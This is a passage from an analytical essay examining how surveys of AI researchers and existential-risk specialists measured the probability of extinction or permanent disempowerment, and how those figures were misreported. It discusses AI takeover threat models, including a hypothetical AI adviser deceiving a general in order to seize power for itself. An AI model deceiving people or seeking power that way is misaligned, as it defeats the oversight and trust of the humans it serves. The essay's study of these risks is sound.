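The wording probably accounts for the rest. People sometimes judge a specific story more probable than a broader event that includes it, a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. Respondents were given a story in the control version but had to think of their own in the general version. Some respondents may also have assumed the loss of control and estimated only how likely it was to end in catastrophe. This conditional probability could be far higher than the probability they were asked for.

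The control version is the closest of the three to an AI takeover as Christiano and Greenblatt understand it, because it excludes deliberate misuse. Subtracting its mean from the general version's should give the probability of catastrophes with other causes, but the result is negative.

### What an answer of 5 percent can contain

Respondents who answer 5 percent could split that probability between extinction and disempowerment with survivors in any proportion. Suppose one researcher agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a misaligned superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but is fairly confident that nobody will build one. This researcher might give 4.9 percent to extinction and 0.1 percent to disempowerment with survivors. A colleague who thinks, like Greenblatt, that about a quarter of takeovers end in extinction might give 1.25 percent to extinction and 3.75 percent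 to disempowerment with survivors. Both would answer 5 percent, although the first thinks extinction is about four times as likely as the second does.

Grace acknowledges in the AI Impacts FAQ that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but she sees some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about problems other than extinction. The researchers' concerns are weak evidence, because people can worry more about a problem that is more likely or more immediate without believing that an AI catastrophe would leave survivors.

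Another part of the 2023 survey asked separately about scenarios resembling the two outcomes. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In one, a powerful AI with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe. In another, misaligned systems gain a great deal of power, and people play a smaller role in decisions. Fewer respondents reported extreme concern about the second scenario than about the first. But the team notes that concern can reflect how likely a scenario seems, how bad it seems, or both. Respondents may have thought a loss of influence was just as likely as a catastrophe but less bad.

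Ezra Karger and colleagues asked about extinction alone in a 2022 forecasting tournament, and the AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3 percent. That is more than half of the 5 percent for the next 100 years, but it doesn't establish extinction's share of that total, because one group's median can't be subtracted from another's. The uncertainty range around the experts' median, about 0.5 to 10 percent, is also compatible with almost any split.

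### What "similarly" asks people to compare

Even respondents who clearly separated extinction from disempowerment had to decide which kinds of disempowerment to count. Permanence is the easier requirement, since it excludes any loss of power that people later reverse. Severity could mean either how much power people lose or how much harm they suffer. If it means lost power, disempowerment is as severe as extinction whenever humanity has no say left in its future, even if life is pleasant. If it means harm, the outcome has to be about as bad as everyone dying, and a long and comfortable life under AI rule probably isn't.

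A respondent's answer can depend heavily on whether they take severity to mean lost power or harm. Nesov gave 20 percent to extinction and 77 percent to comfortable disempowerment. Someone with the same expectations would answer about 97 percent if severity means lost power and about 20 percent if it means harm. A researcher who thought catastrophe much less likely but divided it in the same proportions might answer 5 percent for lost power or 1 percent for harm.

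Grace's phrase "effectively the end of humanity" suggests she had something harsher in mind than Nesov's future, but the question itself doesn't explain this. AI Impacts tested its questions on people who talked through their reasoning as they answered. This should have revealed any wording people found confusing, but two people can read "similarly" without confusion and still interpret it differently.

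The words "of the human species" also make it unclear whether the question covers a small group using AI to rule everyone else permanently. Nearly all humans would be powerless, but humans would still be in charge. Davidson thinks this outcome is more plausible than all humans losing power to AI, and a respondent who agreed with him would have to guess whether to include it.

### How the result became a chance of extinction

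AI Impacts was the first to shorten the phrase. In its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace compared the median for "x-risk from humans failing to control AI" with the median for "human extinction from AI in general", and gave the actual wording in footnotes. One reader objected that she had used two terms for the same outcome in one sentence. The preprint and the journal article both present the results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?".

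In a social media post on 4 January 2024, which DailyAI reproduced, AI Impacts reported a median of 5 percent or more from the 2023 results for "advanced AI leading to human extinction or similar". Readers can tell from "or similar" that the number covers more than extinction, but few would guess that it includes futures in which people are alive.

Most headlines left even that out. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opened with a 5 percent chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". This also mixes up two versions of the question, because the one about control had a median of 10 percent. The text of the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) referred to an "extinction-level event", which is closer to the original.

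FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) reported that almost 58 percent of respondents gave a 5 percent chance to human extinction and other outcomes. That share comes from the older five-option question, where 58 percent gave at least 5 percent, and some gave much more, to "extremely bad" outcomes.

Other reports confused the median with the mean. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called 5 percent the "average estimate" for extinction. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quoted the full wording, including disempowerment, but gave the mean as 5 percent when it was 16.2 percent. The reports tended to make the outcome sound worse than the one in the question, and several understated how worried the average researcher was.

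### Objections to the survey

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers said that the questions themselves encouraged alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part. He objected that some questions require people to assume that machines will outperform humans at every task, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. His objection applies to the five-option question but not to those about extinction or disempowerment, which don't ask respondents to assume anything and which got the higher average answers. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had carefully analysed the risks. Grace largely accepts this, and treats the answers as rough estimates that are useful mainly as evidence against the belief that nobody who works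 on AI is worried.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen. This omission also makes it harder to estimate how many respondents expected people to survive a loss of control, since survival depends largely on how control is lost.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the sample for omitting the main AI ethics conferences, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted. But 59 percent of those who did respond gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. Among respondents with more than twenty years in their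 field, the share was 48 percent.

Other critics pointed to the survey's funders, several of which support effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace replied that much of the money went on paying respondents to make the sample more representative, which would make little sense if the aim were a biased result. Her best evidence against bias is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of superhuman AI also gave a median answer of 5 percent to the extinction and disempowerment questions. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of extinction.

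A harder problem is that people may not be able to express small probabilities at all. Karger and colleagues also questioned college graduates and found that their estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Grace answers that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million risk would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not to 5. This is a good reply to the suggestion that respondents rounded badly, but they might still have thought of a different number if AI Impacts had phrased the question differently. She also says that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that AI researchers may be less susceptible to it.

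### A survey that asked for the biggest worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking experts for the probability of extinction or disempowerment, as AI Impacts does, reveals little about the diversity of their views and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In June and July 2024 they wrote to 99,516 authors of AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 completed surveys. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

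The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to as many as three. Malicious use came up in 10.6 percent of answers, misinformation in 8.8 percent and jobs in 7.1 percent. Existential risk came up in 3.4 percent, and disempowerment, which had its own category, in 1.0 percent. The team concluded that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology and that existential risk gets too much attention in public debate.

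These results don't contradict those of AI Impacts. A researcher who thinks that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending human control, and that it is already flooding elections with false information, could name misinformation as the greater worry. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The London survey measures only which worry comes first, so it may miss a second worry that many people share.

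The separate categories for disempowerment and existential risk also don't distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment that stops short of it. The team defined disempowerment as a loss of human agency or meaning because of automation, which need not be permanent or involve the whole species. Its example of an answer about existential risk was "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", which combines a takeover with extinction, as the AI Impacts question does.

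AI Impacts replied that its own methods were stronger, citing a response rate of 15 percent against 4 percent for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 7.6 percent of the people contacted for the London survey started it, while the completed surveys they analysed amount to 4.3 percent. The 15 percent for AI Impacts also includes people who started but did not finish, so the fairer comparison is with 7.6 percent. AI Impacts still had about twice the response rate, probably in part because it paid people and the London team didn't. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that the people who replied are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

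### The missing 2024 results

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. In July 2025, Grace said they "should be out soon" in reply to a forum post asking for newer figures (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*).

The most recent figures are therefore from October 2023, and AI has advanced much faster than the respondents expected. For example, they thought AI would need about 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but the mathematical results that impressed Christiano came within three years. Newer answers might well be different, but they would probably not show how many researchers expect people to survive, because AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical between surveys so that it can compare results.

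## The 2026 survey of existential risk specialists

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who work on threats to humanity's survival and future, asked attendees how likely extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The median answer was 25 percent, compared with 5 or 10 percent in the much larger survey of AI authors. The organisers also published some comments, which show that respondents had quite different ideas of what disempowerment meant.

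### Who answered, and what the question covered

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a non-profit that supports the effective altruism movement, runs the Summit. In *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, its announcement of an earlier meeting, CEA wrote that it wanted to connect people who work on the risks directly with people who support that work, and that it was not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work. The organisers of the 2026 meeting, however, described its attendees as "leaders and key thinkers" in existential risk and AI safety.

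Fifty-nine of them agreed to share their answers publicly. The organisers acknowledged that these people may differ from those who didn't, which is a further source of bias.

The survey asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The question does not mention AI, so respondents could include other causes, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. At least one respondent did, saying that full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about and that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war. Three of the six published comments mention AI systems, superintelligence or alignment, so some respondents were clearly thinking about AI, but the 25 percent estimate covers the risk from all causes, not from AI alone.

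Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote most of the organisers' report on the results. The organisers checked all the claims by hand and found no errors. This check should catch wrong numbers but is less likely to catch omissions.

### The spread of answers

The mean was 34.1 percent, about nine points above the median. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but a second cluster was at 50 percent and above. Nine people (15 percent of respondents) answered 70 percent or more.

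Those nine people explain most of the gap between the mean and the median. If each of them had answered 25 percent instead, the median would have stayed at or below 25, while the mean would have fallen by at least

9 × (70 − 25) ÷ 59 ≈ 7 percentage points

The median therefore better represents the typical respondent, but it does not show that a sizeable minority thought catastrophe more likely than not. In the online discussion of these results, Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at 35 percent, which is only about equal to the survey's mean estimate for all causes combined up to 2100.

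Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, but the link was weak. The correlation between expected date and estimated risk was −0.25, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Differences in expected dates account for about 6 percent of the variation in the risk estimates. If the two were unrelated, a random sample of 59 would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about once in 18 tries.

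The long deadline may be one reason the link is so weak. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median respondent thought it had an even chance of arriving by 2033, and nobody gave a date later than 2045. Even the latest date leaves about 55 years before the end of the century.

### What respondents counted as disempowerment

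One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw "a significant chance of permanent human disempowerment", and added that this might not make the future bad. The organisers did not publish this person's total risk estimate. If it matched the median of 25 percent, more than 15 percentage points of it would cover outcomes in which humans survive.

This respondent seems to have counted any permanent loss of control, even a pleasant one. Two others used narrower definitions. One excluded futures in which "reflected human preferences", roughly what people would want after careful thought, still have a major influence, even if humans as they exist today are gone. The other counted a future only if humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived. That respondent distinguished this from a future in which people deliberately empower a successor species that keeps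 many of their values, even if AI systems then make the decisions.

Excluding futures without today's humans also affects what counts as extinction. If everyone chose to become a digital mind, a biologist might call the human species extinct, but this respondent might count the future as a good one. Some definitions of existential catastrophe support that classification. Convergence Analysis, a research group, points out that Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to, and that Nick Bostrom uses the word for intelligent life that originates on Earth. However, the Summit question used "human", which is easier to read as meaning our species.

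The remaining comments are harder to classify. The respondent who mentioned nuclear war also found permanent disempowerment hard to define, and asked how much control most of us have over our time even today. Another thought that ceding control would probably go badly whatever alignment methods people used, and that anyone who expects disempowerment should therefore also consider extinction quite likely. A third could not see how humans would keep control of something far more capable than themselves.

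These differences could greatly change a person's answer. Suppose a forecaster holds the following beliefs about the period before 2100, and expects people to survive in every future except the first. The percentages are invented.

| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| Humans die out and leave no successors | 8% |
| AI systems take control, and few human values survive | 10% |
| AI systems take control uninvited, but human values still shape the future | 7% |
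| Humanity deliberately hands control to AI successors that keep many of its values | 10% |
| A few people use AI to rule everyone else permanently | 5% |
| None of these | 60% |

The forecaster's answer to the Summit question then depends on what they count.

| What counts as disempowerment | Answer, including extinction | Part with survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Losing both control and most human values to AI | 18% | 10% |
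| Any loss of control to AI that humanity did not choose | 25% | 17% |
| Any loss of control to AI, chosen or not | 35% | 27% |
| Any loss of control to AI or to a few people | 40% | 32% |

Depending on the definition used, the forecaster could answer anything from 18 to 40 percent without changing their mind about what will happen. Extinction stays at 8 percent under every definition, so the choice affects only how futures with survivors are classified. Two real respondents who answered 18 and 40 percent might likewise agree about the future and differ only in the definition they used.

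The organisers published only six comments from the survey of 59 people, which is too few to tell how common each interpretation was. The comments show that some respondents left out futures that others included. The organisers also presented the results as estimates of existential risk, while noting that several respondents thought permanent disempowerment need not be an existential catastrophe if human values survive.

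### Does rule by a few people count?

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risks should devote more or fewer resources to various dangers. Respondents agreed most strongly about takeovers by humans using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Forty-three of the 59 (73 percent) wanted more or much more work on these. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average was +0.78 for human takeover and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. The negative score came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI after 2032.

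The scores don't show which kind of takeover respondents thought more likely, because someone might want to move resources from a probable danger that many people study to a less probable one that few do. One respondent wanted more work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find human takeover easier to understand. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, guessed that respondents had also interpreted the question differently, with some assuming a fixed budget and so having to ask for less of something, while others could ask for more of everything.

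Many respondents evidently took human takeover seriously, and they had to decide whether to include it in their probability of "human disempowerment". A human takeover would not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, because he counts even a single dictator's whims as human influence over civilisation.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) similarly separates rule by AI from rule by a few people. In an AGI takeover, all humans lose control of the future, whereas in a misuse catastrophe, some humans use AGI to subjugate the rest. The paper presents these risks as a dilemma, because making AGI obey people reduces the risk of a takeover but gives whoever controls it more power than anyone can plausibly be trusted with.

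Other sources define disempowerment by how many people lose power rather than by whether any human keeps it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes rule by a few people using AI as the "political disempowerment of almost all humans". Carlsmith's phrase "~all of humanity" would also fit such a regime, but he limits his argument to misaligned systems.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that concentrated power is not by itself permanent disempowerment, and that one must also explain why the usual means of correction would fail. 80,000 Hours offers several reasons they would: strikes and uprisings would achieve nothing once machines did all the economic and military work, a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign rivals, and AI systems could enforce a dictator's values indefinitely after the dictator's death.

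That last possibility makes Bales's criterion harder to apply. A human shapes civilisation while the dictator is alive, but after the dictator's death no living person does, and people born later have no more say than they would under an AI takeover. Bales allows that humans could in a sense direct civilisation by leaving AI systems a plan to carry out in their absence, and the same might be true of the dead dictator. But if nobody alive can change the plan, humanity seems to have no power left. Rule by a few people could therefore become the permanent disempowerment of everyone.

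It may also be difficult to tell whether people or AI systems are in charge. *New 80k problem profile* reports the objection that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so the difference between a human takeover and an AI takeover would look blurry at the time. A general might believe that an AI adviser was helping him seize a country while the adviser was using him to seize it for itself.

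Most people could survive such a regime, and some might live well. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could make people materially richer than today's richest if the rulers allowed it, and that rulers who were certain of keeping power would have less reason to torture dissidents or restrict speech. It does not find these arguments especially compelling, because rulers might be cruel out of spite or ideology, and nobody could stop them. Ord uses "enforced dystopia" for a terrible future that only some of the people in it want. Rule by a few could therefore be an existential catastrophe even if humanity never lost control in Bales's sense.

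Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that current models are nicer, more patient and more honest than people usually are, so future systems may come closer to human moral standards than a randomly chosen human would. If so, a respondent who cared mainly about whether good values survive would have more reason to count rule by a few people than to count rule by AI. However, the good behavior of today's models is weak evidence about an AI that has seized the world, since the seizure suggests that something went wrong with its values. Forethought also concedes that future training may focus more on economic output and less on making models helpful, honest and harmless.

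"Human disempowerment" most naturally refers to humans as a species, which would exclude a regime with a human ruler. But a respondent could also reasonably take it to mean most people losing any say in their future. The respondent who asked how far people control their own time was already thinking about individuals. In the invented example, including rule by a few people adds five points to the answer, but the difference could be much larger for someone who feared such rule more than AI takeover.

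### Objections to who was invited

Kulveit objected that the organisers had chosen people who largely shared one set of views. He associated these views with effective altruism and two of its centres, the Constellation offices in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford, and guessed that they made up perhaps 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also complained of an echo chamber, saying that the organisers invited people who already leaned towards certain ideas, gave them memos by prominent members of the group arguing for those ideas, polled them, and reported that leaders in the field agreed.

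Ollie Rodriguez, replying for the organisers, accepted that the guests were selected to some extent for their views, and thought this fair for an event about existential risk. Rodriguez confirmed that the agenda and some of the most popular memos emphasised human takeover, and that some people answered the survey after reading them. But attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and many people had probably filled in the survey before reading any, though Rodriguez did not have full data on the timing. This part of the dispute mostly concerns support for work on human takeover, since the memos Kulveit complained about were arguments for that priority, not estimates of extinction.

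The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo thought Rodriguez had missed the point, because several other groups also care about existential risk. He listed people around MIRI, the Pause AI campaign, academic machine learning and Anthropic, and those who, like Kulveit and himself, see AI safety as partly a social and political problem. An attendee replied that about half of these five groups were decently represented. Ngo was more concerned that the survey averaged the views of a few real thought leaders with those of many other people. He suggested checking whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus, and expected the Summit to do neither very well nor very badly by that test.

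Another reader pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and that researchers who focus on AI's present harms rarely attend such events. The survey may therefore overstate agreement about when AGI will arrive, as well as the level of concern.

Inviting a wider range of people could have moved the estimate either way. Academic researchers would probably have lowered it, judging by the survey of AI authors, but people from MIRI would probably have raised it, given their high answers in Bensinger's survey. If they shared the views of Yudkowsky and Soares, who lead MIRI's work, they would also have shifted the balance from disempowerment without extinction towards extinction.
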